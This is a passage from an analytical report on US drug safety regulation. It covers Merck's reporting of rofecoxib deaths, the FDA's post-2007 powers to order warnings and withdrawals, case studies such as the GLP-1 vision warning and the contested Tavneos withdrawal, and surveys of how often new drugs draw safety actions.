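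Merck tested whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Trial 078 enrolled 1,457 people with mild memory problems, and trial 091 enrolled 692 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's. In each trial, half the patients took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and half took placebo. These trials reassured the FDA because patients on rofecoxib did not have more heart attacks and strokes than patients on placebo. But more patients on rofecoxib died, and Merck counted the deaths in two ways.

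An on-treatment count includes only deaths that occur while patients are taking the drug or shortly afterwards. An intention-to-treat count includes deaths among all patients assigned to the group, even those who stopped the drug early. If ten patients stop a drug because it makes their legs swell, and three of them die of heart failure two months later, an on-treatment count that ends 14 days after the last tablet misses all three deaths, while an intention-to-treat count includes them.

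Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, compared the figures Merck gave the FDA in July 2001 with an analysis that a Merck statistician had completed that April.

| Deaths | Sent to the FDA: rofecoxib | Sent to the FDA: placebo | Internal analysis: rofecoxib | Internal analysis: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 091 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
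| Trial 078 | 15 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| Both | 29 | 17 | 34 | 12 |

Both counts total 46 deaths. If the drug had no effect on mortality, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 17 would occur by chance about once in ten trials, and one at least as uneven as 34 to 12 about once in 600. The internal analysis gave a relative risk of 2.99 (95% interval 1.55 to 5.77).

Leaving out patients who had stopped treatment explains the difference in trial 078 but not in trial 091. In trial 078, the figures Merck sent to the FDA ended 14 days after the last tablet and contained six fewer deaths on rofecoxib. In trial 091, Merck instead counted deaths for three months after the study ended, which added five deaths on placebo and one on rofecoxib. Both choices made the drug look safer.

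An on-treatment count can be justified because, if a drug is dangerous only while people take it, including deaths long afterwards hides the harm among unrelated deaths. In the published report on trial 078, 11 patients assigned to rofecoxib and one assigned to placebo died more than 48 weeks after they stopped treatment, and the drug seems unlikely to have caused deaths so much later. But the plan for these trials specified intention-to-treat analysis for safety, and Merck had already done that analysis.

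The FDA noticed the excess deaths anyway. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the safety monitoring board and the ethics boards knew about the deaths and had considered whether trial 078 should continue. Merck answered that the trial had no monitoring board and that the company had not told the ethics boards because it saw no safety issue. It called the differences small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Yet Merck's slides for a meeting the month before, which also covered a third Alzheimer's trial, showed a relative risk of death of 2.43 by the on-treatment method (*P* = 0.015) and 2.56 by intention to treat (*P* = 0.001), so chance was an unlikely explanation by either method.

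Trial 078 continued for about two more years, during which 20 more patients assigned to rofecoxib and 12 more assigned to placebo died. Psaty and Kronmal believe that a monitoring board would have stopped the trial. By the end, the two trials had recorded 57 deaths on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo. Heart disease accounted for 21 of the deaths on rofecoxib and six on placebo.

Kronmal had been a paid expert for patients suing Merck, but Psaty had not worked for either side. *Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception*, a news report copied by the law firm Terrell Hogan, quotes Fitzpatrick's defense of Merck. He said the company had hidden nothing, because the excess was "quite clear" in the on-treatment figures and the other deaths "would not have changed the analysis". He is right that the FDA could see an excess, since the agency asked about it, but the additional deaths raised the crude relative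 risk from 1.7 to 2.9. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

### Pressure on critics

Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford researcher and former Merck consultant, told the Senate Finance Committee that he had repeatedly asked the company for more of VIGOR's heart data. He testified that he was then warned that a Merck executive could make life difficult for him at Stanford, and that Merck cancelled several of his lectures after he raised the issue in public. A company may choose its speakers, so the alleged warning is more serious than the cancelled lectures, but the evidence for it is Singh's own account.

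Critics of other drugs have described similar treatment. Bennett, Hoque and colleagues (2020), in *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, looked at 18 clinicians who had published early reports of severe harms from 15 drugs and one device. The drugs included rosiglitazone, bone-strengthening bisphosphonates and COX-2 inhibitors. Eleven clinicians reported personal or professional repercussions. Five said company executives had threatened them, and three described lawsuits or threats of lawsuits. One professor lost an academic post after his study appeared.

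Some of these cases show how pressure might slow a warning. One investigator had linked phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient in cold remedies and diet pills, to strokes. He feared that its maker would sue if he wrote to the FDA before writing to the company, so he told the agency orally. Two cardiologists separately asked the maker of a weight-loss treatment, fenfluramine with phentermine, about patients with damaged heart valves. Company staff reportedly told each doctor that the drugs were an unlikely cause. The doctors later published their cases together, and the maker withdrew fenfluramine in 1997.

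Bennett's team found the clinicians through a network of colleagues, and at least one of the 18 was also an author of the study, so the 61 percent figure is not an estimate for doctors in general. Everyone in the sample had published, so the study could not include doctors who were threatened into silence. It shows that clinicians who report harms sometimes face retaliation, but not how many reports retaliation prevents.

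### VIGOR's safety board and the journal

A trial's safety monitoring board sees interim results that the investigators do not, and can recommend stopping early, so its members should have no stake in the outcome. The chairman of VIGOR's board owned Merck shares, and around the time the trial ended he agreed to a consulting contract with the company. A Merck statistician also attended the board's meetings. By December 1999 the board had seen more heart problems in patients taking rofecoxib than in those taking naproxen, and it let the trial continue.

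The board's decision to continue the trial has an innocent explanation. Patients on rofecoxib were also having fewer stomach bleeds, and stopping early would have left both findings less certain. The trial ended three months later anyway, so a stricter board could have stopped it at most three months sooner. The ties matter mainly because they left outsiders unable to tell whether the board had judged the heart data impartially.

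The New England Journal of Medicine also had a financial interest. Companies buy reprints of favourable articles to give to doctors, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2006 that the medical journal had sold 929,400 reprints of the VIGOR article, mostly to Merck, for an estimated $697,000 or more. That income gave the editors a reason not to scrutinise the article, and they did not question it publicly until December 2005. Nobody has produced evidence that the money influenced them, and their explanation for the delay is plausible.

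### The FDA's fees and its divided role

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their applications, and the agency has agreed to review deadlines in return. Critics argue that this makes the regulator depend on the industry it regulates, although the FDA collects the same fee whether or not it approves a drug. Limits on how the agency could spend the fees were more relevant in this case. Until 2002 the fees paid for reviews before approval but not for monitoring afterwards, and the law that changed this covered only newly approved drugs. The FDA therefore had more money to review rofecoxib quickly than to monitor it after approval.

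The FDA also had a conflict of interest, because the office that had approved rofecoxib decided whether to restrict it, and a restriction could look like an admission that the approval had been a mistake. David Graham, the FDA scientist behind the Kaiser study, made this argument to the senators in November 2004 and described the agency as "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx".

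Graham also said that his supervisors had delayed his study. Steven Galson, who led the FDA's drug centre, replied that their e-mails were part of scientific review and "a totally normal process", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. Reviewers routinely ask authors to tone down conclusions. Even if Graham's account is correct, the argument came only weeks before Merck withdrew the drug, so it cannot explain why the drug stayed on the market for the preceding four years.

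### The advisers' votes in February 2005

A week after 32 outside advisers voted on the COX-2 inhibitors, the New York Times reported that ten of them had financial ties to the companies concerned and that their votes had decided two of the results.

| Drug | All advisers: for sale, against | Ten with ties: for, against | The rest: for, against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valdecoxib | 17, 13 | 9, 1 | 8, 12 |
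| Rofecoxib | 17, 15 | 9, 1 | 8, 14 |

Two advisers without ties to the drug makers abstained on valdecoxib. The vote on celecoxib was 31 to 1 in favour of keeping it on the market, so the ten advisers with ties could not have changed the outcome.

If financial ties had made no difference, a split so favourable among those ten would occur by chance about once in 90 votes for valdecoxib and once in 170 for rofecoxib. The ten therefore differed from the other voters in some way, but the payments were not necessarily the reason. Companies may hire specialists who already think well of their products, and specialists who treat severe arthritis may care more about keeping several painkillers available. Excluding people with ties would prevent payments from influencing the vote, but it would also exclude some of the most experienced doctors.

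The votes did not determine what happened to either drug, since neither was on sale two months later.

### Merck's defence and the legal outcomes

Merck's general defence was that its scientists had believed in the drug. They had reason to expect stomach damage and designed their trials to look for it. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, an otherwise critical article, calls this focus "not as careless as it sounds". Merck also paid for some of the research that first raised the question of heart risk.

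Patients' lawyers answered with a March 2000 e-mail in which Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's laboratories, apparently feared that the heart risk was "mechanism based", meaning that the way the drug worked caused it. California Healthline's *Merck Considered Reformulation of Vioxx To Address Safety Risks* reports that they also produced a memo about reformulating rofecoxib, which they read as an attempt to counter its tendency to cause clots. The e-mail shows that Scolnick took this possibility seriously when he first saw VIGOR's results. The memo is more ambiguous, because a company that believed its drug merely lacked naproxen's protection might also want to add that protection.

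Merck's board commissioned its own inquiry from John Martin, a former federal judge. His report, published in 2006, concluded that the company's managers had acted with integrity and had reasonable grounds for their decisions at the time. Martin had access to staff and files that outside critics lacked. But Merck chose and paid him, so his inquiry had the same kind of conflict of interest as the papers by the patients' experts, but in Merck's favor.

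In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to plead guilty to promoting rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Merck paid a criminal fine of about $321 million and a further $628 million in a civil settlement.

Merck's guilty plea concerned only the unapproved use. The civil settlement covered allegations that its representatives had made misleading statements about heart safety, but it did not establish that the allegations were true. Bennett and colleagues therefore overstate what the case established when they describe the payments as partly for failing to inform the FDA and physicians about harms.

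Together these payments came to about $5.8 billion. At the 2003 rate, Merck would have sold about $6 billion of rofecoxib in the 29 months between the 2002 label and the withdrawal. Only part of that revenue would have been profit, and a stronger warning would have reduced sales without ending them, so Merck probably did not gain overall from waiting. However, Merck received the revenue immediately and made the payments three to seven years after the withdrawal.

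### Which conduct delayed the limits

Merck's objection to the FDA's draft label in October 2001 is the clearest case of an interested party slowing a safety decision. Six more months of negotiation followed and produced a milder label. Merck may have sincerely believed that the evidence did not justify a warning, but its objection still delayed the decision.

Merck completed an analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials in April 2001 but did not give it to the FDA until about two years later. It is less certain whether the agency would have acted sooner if it had received the analysis earlier. It already knew of an excess of deaths from all causes when it approved the 2002 label, and did not insist that the label mention it. A relative risk of 3 might have led the agency to do so, particularly because the label cited both trials as showing no excess of serious clotting events on rofecoxib.

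The promotion, the ghostwritten articles and the sales force's silence could have kept doctors prescribing a drug they would otherwise have avoided. The documents show what Merck did but not how many prescriptions resulted. The VIGOR article left out three heart attacks, misleading its readers but not the FDA, which had the full count.

Singh thinks Merck avoided a dedicated heart trial for commercial reasons. If he is right, that would explain more of the delay than anything described above. Merck's decision to combine the heart results of three placebo trials postponed the answer, which fits his explanation, but it also fits the company's claim that those trials would settle the question.

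## How evidence becomes a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal

In 2001, the FDA could not order Merck to add a heart warning to rofecoxib's label. Congress gave the agency the power to order safety changes to drug labels in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The Act also let the FDA require safety studies after approval and impose restricted-use programmes, but it left the procedure for withdrawing an approval largely unchanged.

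### The powers of 2007

The FDA can now require a company to study a known serious risk, follow up a signal of one, or look for one that existing data suggest. It can do this at approval, or later if new safety information emerges. It can require a clinical trial only if an observational study would not answer the question.

For label changes, the Act sets a timetable.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since the notice |
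|---|---|---|
| The FDA notifies the company of new safety information | | 0 |
| The company proposes new wording, or explains in writing why the label should stay as it is | 30 days | 30 |
| If the FDA disagrees, the two sides negotiate | 30 days, unless the FDA extends the talks | 60 |
| The FDA may order the change | 15 days | 75 |
| The company submits the ordered wording | 15 days | 90 |

The company has five days to appeal an order, and the FDA can shorten every deadline if public health requires it. The timetable does not limit how long the agency may take to decide that a signal warrants a notice.

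A company that defies an order faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation, which can reach $10 million if the violation continues. Merck earned $10 million from rofecoxib in about a day and a half. Selling the drug also becomes illegal, which is a more serious threat than the fines.

If the FDA requires a restricted-use programme for a drug already on sale, the company normally has 120 days to propose one. The Act also prohibits the FDA from unduly burdening patients' access to the drug.

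The burden of proof shifts as the steps become more severe.

| Action | What the FDA has to find | What then falls to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Required study | A known or suspected serious risk that existing data cannot settle | Running the study on the agreed timetable |
| Ordered warning | New safety information, with reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm | Accepting the change or arguing against it in writing |
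| Restricted-use programme | That the programme is necessary for the benefits to outweigh the risks | Designing and running it |
| Withdrawal | New information that undermines the case for the drug's safety or benefit, or a false statement in the application | Proving that the drug is safe and works |

### An ordinary warning: GLP-1 drugs and loss of vision

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. They include semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Some patients taking them have developed non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which the optic nerve suddenly loses part of its blood supply. NAION is painless, usually affects one eye and often causes permanent loss of sight. It affects 2 to 10 in every 100,000 adults over 50, according to CBS News' *GLP-1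 drugs, popular for weight loss, get FDA warning*.

In July 2024 doctors at a specialist eye clinic in Boston reported more NAION among their patients on semaglutide. The risk was 4.28 times higher in people with diabetes and 7.64 times higher in people taking the drug for their weight, according to a lawyer's blog post, *Risk of NAION With Semaglutide Medicines is 2 Times Higher Than SGLT2i*. Patients at such a clinic may already have eye problems, so these figures could not be applied to ordinary users, but they were alarming enough for the FDA to start a review.

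The FDA pooled 126 trials covering more than 134,000 patients, according to Fox 5 NY's *What is NAION?*. BioSpace's *FDA orders class-wide GLP-1 label update* reports that the agency found 15 probable cases of NAION, ten on GLP-1 drugs and five on placebo. The rates were 6.4 per 100,000 patient-years on the drugs and 3.8 on placebo, a relative risk of about 1.7. The difference is about one extra case for every 38,000 people treated for a year.

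With so few cases, the result is very uncertain. A rough confidence interval needs only the relative risk and the two counts:

exp[ln(1.68) ± 1.96 × √(1/10 + 1/5)] = 0.6 to 4.9

The drugs could therefore have reduced the risk by 40 percent or increased it almost fivefold. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a 1.7-fold increase requires about 115 cases, which would take about 2.3 million patient-years to observe. The 126 trials included about 290,000 patient-years.

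Health records cover far more people but introduce confounding, because diabetes and sleep apnoea are both risk factors for NAION and reasons to prescribe these drugs. The FDA therefore used its Sentinel network to compare GLP-1 drugs with two other classes of diabetes medicine. It found no higher risk than with SGLT2 inhibitors, but a higher risk than with DPP-4 inhibitors. Doctors often choose both GLP-1 drugs and SGLT2 inhibitors for diabetics with heart or kidney disease, so the patients in that comparison were probably more alike, making it the fairer of the two.

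Other researchers made the same comparison and got a different result. In their study of 588,168 American veterans, the risk of a rare optic nerve problem was slightly higher with GLP-1 drugs than with SGLT2 inhibitors, according to epocrates' *Do GLP-1 drugs raise rare optic nerve risk vs. SGLT2 inhibitors?* (2026). For semaglutide the risk was about double, according to U.S. Medicine's *Absolute Incidence Is Low, but Risk Is Significant*.

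Using insurance claims, Kamika Reynolds of Rutgers University and her colleagues found a higher risk with GLP-1 drugs than with both classes. Over 18 months, 8.5 in 10,000 GLP-1 users developed ischaemic optic neuropathy, compared with 5.5 in 10,000 people in a comparison group, according to HealthDay's *GLP-1 receptor agonist use linked to higher risk for ischemic optic neuropathy* (2026). That excess is nearly eight times the one in the trials, perhaps because the claims study counted a broader diagnosis. An epocrates summary of this study and another published the same day quotes the researchers' caution that "observed differences may reflect residual confounding".

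The remaining evidence added little. Doctors had reported cases with every GLP-1 drug currently sold, but patients on these drugs often have other risk factors, which made the reports hard to interpret. Animal data showed no mechanism.

On 9 November 2026 the FDA (2026) required all makers of GLP-1 drugs to describe a "potential increased risk" in the Warnings and Precautions section. Novo Nordisk replied that the data do not establish cause and effect, which may be true, but a warning requires only reasonable evidence. Most patients lose nothing by reading about a very rare harm, and a few may recognise the symptoms sooner. Joseph Rizzo, a co-author of the 2024 paper, supports the warning and does not discourage people from taking the drugs.

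The decision to include the whole class is easier to question. Eli Lilly pointed out that the FDA's announcement cites no findings specific to Lilly's medicines, and much of the published evidence concerns semaglutide. European regulators had warned only about semaglutide. They opened a review in December 2024 and concluded in June 2025 that the drug roughly doubled the risk and that up to one user in 10,000 would be affected, according to Armstrong's *EU Regulators Confirm Rare Vision Loss Risk for Novo’s Semaglutide*.

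The European review took about six months, and the FDA made its announcement 28 months after the Boston paper. The statutory timetable covers only the steps after that announcement. If the FDA sent its notices on 9 November and does not extend the talks, the last deadline for new label wording is 7 February 2027.

### A boxed warning: Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. In a single infusion, a virus carries a shortened version of a missing muscle gene into the body. The FDA first approved it in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk. A year later it widened the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk. For patients who could no longer walk, it relied on the amount of new muscle protein, which it considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

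In March 2025 the maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, disclosed that a teenager had died of acute liver failure after treatment. In June it disclosed a second such death. Both patients had lost the ability to walk, and Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy to that group. On 18 July the FDA asked it to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later. It resumed supply for patients who could walk after the FDA agreed to this on 28 July.

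Two deaths from a rare event soon after an infusion were persuasive evidence of harm even without a comparison group, as the muscle injuries on cerivastatin had been. Liver injury was already a known effect of the therapy, and Duchenne does not cause sudden liver failure. It was harder to judge whether the benefit justified the risk, and the answer differed between patients who can walk and those who cannot. On 14 November 2025 the FDA approved a boxed warning about liver failure and removed the approval for patients who cannot walk. It also required a further safety study of about 200 patients.

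Sarepta had said in mid-July that it would accept a boxed warning, but the final label still took another four months. The pause in shipments, which Sarepta agreed to under pressure, protected patients much sooner. The FDA had more leverage over Sarepta than over Merck because it can suspend the licence of a biological product, such as a gene therapy, if it finds a danger to health.

The FDA can also add a boxed warning decades after approval. In January 2025 it added one about severe allergic reactions to glatiramer, a multiple sclerosis drug on sale since the 1990s, according to the FDA's *2025 Drug Safety Communications* (2025).

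### Lifting a restriction: clozapine

Clozapine treats people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped, and those at risk of repeated suicidal behaviour. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a potentially fatal drop in the white blood cells that fight infection. Regular blood tests can detect the drop early, so from the drug's early years American makers made its supply conditional on testing. The 2007 Act brought such arrangements under the new rules for restricted-use programmes.

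The programme enrolled prescribers, pharmacies and patients, and pharmacies had to check a patient's test results before dispensing. This protected patients whose doctors might have forgotten the tests, but a missing form or late result could interrupt treatment even when the patient's blood was normal. Patients and carers told the FDA's advisers in November 2024 that the programme sometimes kept patients from getting the drug.

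The FDA (2025) asked whether the risk had changed since approval in 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how often they did the tests. It used published research, spontaneous reports and studies of health records, together covering 20 years. The risk was still highest in the first months and never fell to zero. But doctors understood it better, and the advisers concluded that mandatory paperwork and training were no longer needed for safe use.

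The FDA ended the programme on 13 June 2025, about seven months after the advisers met. The boxed warning remains, and the FDA still recommends the same blood tests, but pharmacists no longer have to see the results. The legal question was whether the programme was still necessary for clozapine's benefits to outweigh its risks, so the FDA could end it without finding that the drug had become safer, and the makers did not have to prove that it had.

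However, the studies covered years when doctors were subject to testing requirements, so they cannot show how many will keep testing now that the requirement has gone. The FDA reasonably expected habit and the label to be enough, but only records of blood tests and neutropenia after June 2025 can show whether it was right.

### How the FDA withdraws an approval

Most withdrawals are voluntary, as rofecoxib's and valdecoxib's were. If a company refuses, the FDA must follow a procedure set out in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The main grounds are:

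- experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe in its approved use
- new evidence, weighed with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe
- new information leaves the drug without substantial evidence that it works
- the application contained an untrue statement of material fact.

The FDA therefore does not always have to prove harm. It can argue that the evidence for the drug has collapsed.

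The director of the FDA's drug centre begins the withdrawal process by publishing a notice. The company has 30 days to request a hearing and 60 days to submit its data. If it doesn't request a hearing, it loses the approval. If it does but cannot point to a genuine dispute over facts, the FDA commissioner can rule without one. At a hearing, the company must prove that the drug is safe and effective. The commissioner, who heads the agency, then decides the case brought by the agency's own staff.

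The commissioner has no deadline for deciding whether to withdraw a drug, and sales may continue until the decision. If the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, however, the health secretary can suspend its approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. A company that loses its case against withdrawal has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and an appeal does not keep the drug on sale unless the court orders it.

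### A contested withdrawal: Tavneos

Tavneos (avacopan) treats ANCA-associated vasculitis, a group of rare diseases in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels, often in the kidneys and lungs. Doctors usually treat these diseases with steroids and other drugs that suppress the immune system. Steroids have serious side effects, and patients hoped Tavneos would let them take lower doses. The American company ChemoCentryx developed the drug, and Amgen bought the company in 2022.

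The FDA approved Tavneos in October 2021 based on one trial, ADVOCATE, which compared it with prednisone, a steroid, in 331 patients. The primary reviewers had not recommended approval, and the 18 outside advisers had split. Because the safety data were limited, the agency used powers it gained in 2007 to require a further study of the drug's risks, including liver damage. Four years later, that study had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients.

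The evidence that undermined the trial came out of a lawsuit, as much of the evidence on rofecoxib and cerivastatin had. Shareholders were suing ChemoCentryx for fraud, and in May 2025 they filed a report by their expert, Marc Walton. It described what had happened after the trial ended in 2019, and Amgen confirmed the main facts to the FDA that August. The agency's formal notice, FDA's *ChemoCentryx, Inc.; Proposal To Withdraw Approval of New Drug Application for TAVNEOS* (2026), sets out the sequence:

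- 5 November 2019: the contractor running the database checks the data, locks them and reveals who took which drug.
- 8 November: the main result, sustained remission at 52 weeks, misses statistical significance (P = 0.1025).
- 12 November: a further check finds no errors. Two ChemoCentryx officials then search for patients judged not to be in remission whose results might change.
- 13 November: they choose nine patients, six on Tavneos and three on prednisone. A consultant calculates that switching five of the six would make the result significant.
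- 14 November: they send the nine cases to the head of the committee that judged remission, and he switches those five.
- 20 November: the company locks the database again, and the new analysis gives P = 0.0132.

ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only the later analysis, in which Tavneos led by 12.5 percentage points. The five switched patients account for about three of those points.

The doctor who judged the nine cases again did not know which drug each patient had taken, but that could not remove the bias, which came from the choice of cases. The officials looked mainly at patients judged not to be in remission, so they were likely to find errors that had counted against the drug and miss errors that had counted in its favor. None of the three prednisone patients could have changed the 52-week result, because two had left the trial early and the third had taken too much steroid.

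One of the five changes did correct a data-entry error. Interpolating between the two test results suggests that correcting that error alone would have given a P value of about 0.07, still short of significance.

The FDA asked Amgen on 16 January 2026 to withdraw Tavneos, and Amgen refused on 28 January, according to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*. The agency published its formal proposal on 30 April, citing the lack of substantial evidence of benefit and the untrue statements in the application.

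Liver injury is not one of the legal grounds, although it makes the case more urgent. The FDA had identified 76 cases, including eight deaths and seven patients with disappearing bile ducts. It judged four of the 76 probably linked to the drug and the rest possibly linked. These reports don't establish how often the injury occurs, and some liver risk was already on the label at approval. A company could argue that patients with a dangerous disease should accept such a risk only if the drug had been shown to work. The FDA's choice of grounds therefore meant it did not have to show exactly how dangerous Tavneos is.

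The FDA's review of cases ran to October 2024, but the agency did not publish its liver warning until 31 March 2026.

Amgen filed its defence on 23 July 2026. It argues that ChemoCentryx corrected a small number of errors without altering clinical data, but concedes that ChemoCentryx did not tell the FDA (UA.News, *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US*). It also cites 71 studies of more than 2,200 patients in ordinary care, and a new blinded assessment of ADVOCATE by the Duke Clinical Research Institute. In that assessment, patients on Tavneos reduced their steroid use by an average of 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for those on prednisone (BioSpace, *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request*).

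The FDA had rejected any such reassessment in advance. It argues that each new analysis raises the chance of a false positive, and that accepting reassessments would teach companies to deceive the agency and ask for another try if caught. Yet it relied on a reassessment of RECORD, also by researchers at Duke, when it lifted the restrictions on rosiglitazone. The cases differ because ADVOCATE had already failed its planned analysis, while critics of RECORD suspected that its original count had missed events. An independent reassessment can still be informative, even if it cannot restore the validity of the original test.

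By Amgen's own account, though, Duke found that Tavneos worked as well as prednisone. In 2016 the FDA had told ChemoCentryx that it would consider approval only if the drug proved superior at 52 weeks. Amgen's stronger argument may be that achieving equal results with less steroid is worthwhile, but the FDA approved a different claim.

Amgen had asked for a hearing on 1 June. At the end of October the withdrawal was still only a proposal, and Tavneos stays on the market until Amgen removes it or the commissioner orders its removal. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November, according to Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, although analysts did not expect this to disrupt the agency. American sales were about $420 million in 2025, based on figures in BioSpace's *Amgen continues to defend Tavneos as global regulatory pressure mounts*,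 so Amgen earns about $35 million in revenue for each month the process lasts.

### The European referral and the other regulators

In the European Union, the Commission or a national government can refer a medicine to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's expert committees review the evidence and recommend whether to keep, change, suspend or revoke the authorisation. The usual test is whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The Commission then issues a decision that binds every member state. A company can ask for a re-examination and later go to the EU's courts, but it has no right to an American-style hearing before the decision.

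The European review of Tavneos became public on 30 January 2026, and the Commission revoked the authorisation in early August. *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports the regulators' criticism of the trial. The regulators also considered the later data and new analyses of ADVOCATE but found them insufficient to show a benefit, according to *Avacopan wird in der EU verboten* (2026), from the German drug bulletin Gute Pillen – Schlechte Pillen. Europe thus decided much the same dispute while the FDA was still considering whether to hold a hearing.

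| Regulator | Position on Tavneos by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Proposed withdrawal in April; on sale while Amgen seeks a hearing |
| European Union | Revoked in August |
| United Kingdom | Closed to new patients in September; full withdrawal due on 1 March 2027 |
| Canada | Removal announced; existing patients can obtain it until 22 May 2027 |
| Japan | New warnings about liver damage and deaths |

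British and Canadian regulators no longer allow new patients to start Tavneos because it lacks adequate evidence of benefit, and they have given existing patients about six months to change treatment safely, according to BioSpace's *Tavneos no longer available for new patients in UK* and Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*. In the United States, the FDA has advised doctors to discuss the alternatives with their patients, but doctors may still prescribe Tavneos to new patients.

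## How fast safety actions come and what they change

The FDA proposed withdrawing Tavneos more than four years after approving it, and required an eye warning on GLP-1 drugs 28 months after the first alarming study. Researchers have followed hundreds of drugs from approval to find out whether such intervals are normal, recording when a regulator or maker acted on a safety problem. Fewer studies have examined whether these actions changed what doctors prescribed or made patients safer.

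### Six surveys of new drugs

*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) counted only the most serious actions on American drugs, new boxed warnings and withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) also counted safety communications, which the FDA issues to tell doctors and the public about a new risk. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) used similar categories for drugs approved up to 2019. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) covered Canada and counted only withdrawals.

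Two other surveys included milder actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) counted every new entry under Warnings and Precautions, as well as the more serious actions. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease go on sale because it improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, before trials have confirmed that patients benefit. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) counted any safety-related label change for drugs that treat rare diseases.

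| Survey | New drugs | Followed until | Drugs with a safety action | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, approved 1975–1999 | 2000 | 56 (10.2%) | Half of the withdrawals came within 2 years |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | February 2017 | 71 (32.0%) | Median 4.2 years to the first action |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560, approved 2001–2019 | December 2024 | 130 (23.2%) | Most first actions came after more than a year |
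| Lexchin | 528, approved 1990–2009 | October 2013 | 22 (4.2%) | Median 3.5 years to withdrawal |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, approved 2011–2020 | April 2025 | 36 (69.2%) | Median 2.2 years to the first action |
| Fan and colleagues | 214, approved 1999–2018 | December 2019 | 148 (69.2%) | Average 4.0 years to the first severe action |

### Why the rates run from 4 to 69 percent

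Estimates of how often drugs face safety actions vary mostly because researchers count different things. Fan and colleagues' study is the clearest example because it used several definitions for the same 214 drugs. Of these, 69.2 percent had some safety-related label change, 14.5 percent had a severe one (a suspension, or a new or strengthened boxed warning), and 3.7 percent received their first boxed warning. None was withdrawn for safety reasons.

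The cancer drugs seem to have far more safety problems than the drugs in Downing's 2017 survey only because the two studies use different definitions. By the survey's definition, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs, or 23 percent, had a safety problem: six gained a new boxed warning, four were the subject of safety communications, and two left the market for safety reasons. The total would be lower if any drug was counted twice. In the survey, the share was 21.4 percent for cancer and blood drugs and 60 percent for psychiatric drugs, according to Janet Fricker of the news site ecancer.

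Withdrawals alone are a poor measure of safety because, as *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* points out, they are rare and depend on more than a drug's risks. The 123 actions in the 2017 survey included only three withdrawals, of a bowel drug, a psoriasis drug and valdecoxib (Bextra), according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*.

The length of follow-up matters too. Lasser's survey ended in 2000, so rofecoxib and cerivastatin, both approved in the late 1990s, would count in it as drugs without a serious problem. Her team allowed for this with the Kaplan-Meier method, which uses each drug only for the years in which somebody was watching it. Suppose 100 drugs have been on sale for 20 years and another 100 for only five. Ten of the 200 receive a boxed warning in their first five years, five from each group, and ten of the older group's remaining 95 receive one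 later. The crude share is 20 of 200, or 10 percent. The Kaplan-Meier estimate multiplies the chances of escaping in each period:

Share with a warning after 20 years = 1 − (190/200) × (85/95) = 15 percent

Lasser's team used this method to estimate that 20 percent of new drugs would receive a boxed warning or leave the market within 25 years, about twice the share they had observed. California Healthline's *One in Ten Prescription Drugs Either Pulled from Market, Get Label Warning* reports that they made the projection because many of the 548 drugs were recent. The FDA thought the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). The estimate does assume that newer drugs will fare like older ones.

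An update extended the sample to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. Half of all boxed warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, The Hospitalist reported, and some withdrawals came as late as 30 years after launch. The table's medians of two to four years therefore cover only problems that surfaced during fairly short follow-up, and are a poor guide to how long a typical harm takes to come to light.

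### Riskier drugs or better detection

If the share of drugs with warnings rises, regulators may be approving more drugs with serious harms or detecting more of those harms. Suppose 20 percent of new drugs have a serious hidden harm and the regulator detects half of these within ten years, so 10 percent of drugs receive a warning. That figure would rise to 15 percent if 30 percent of drugs were harmful, or if the regulator detected three-quarters of the harmful drugs instead of half.

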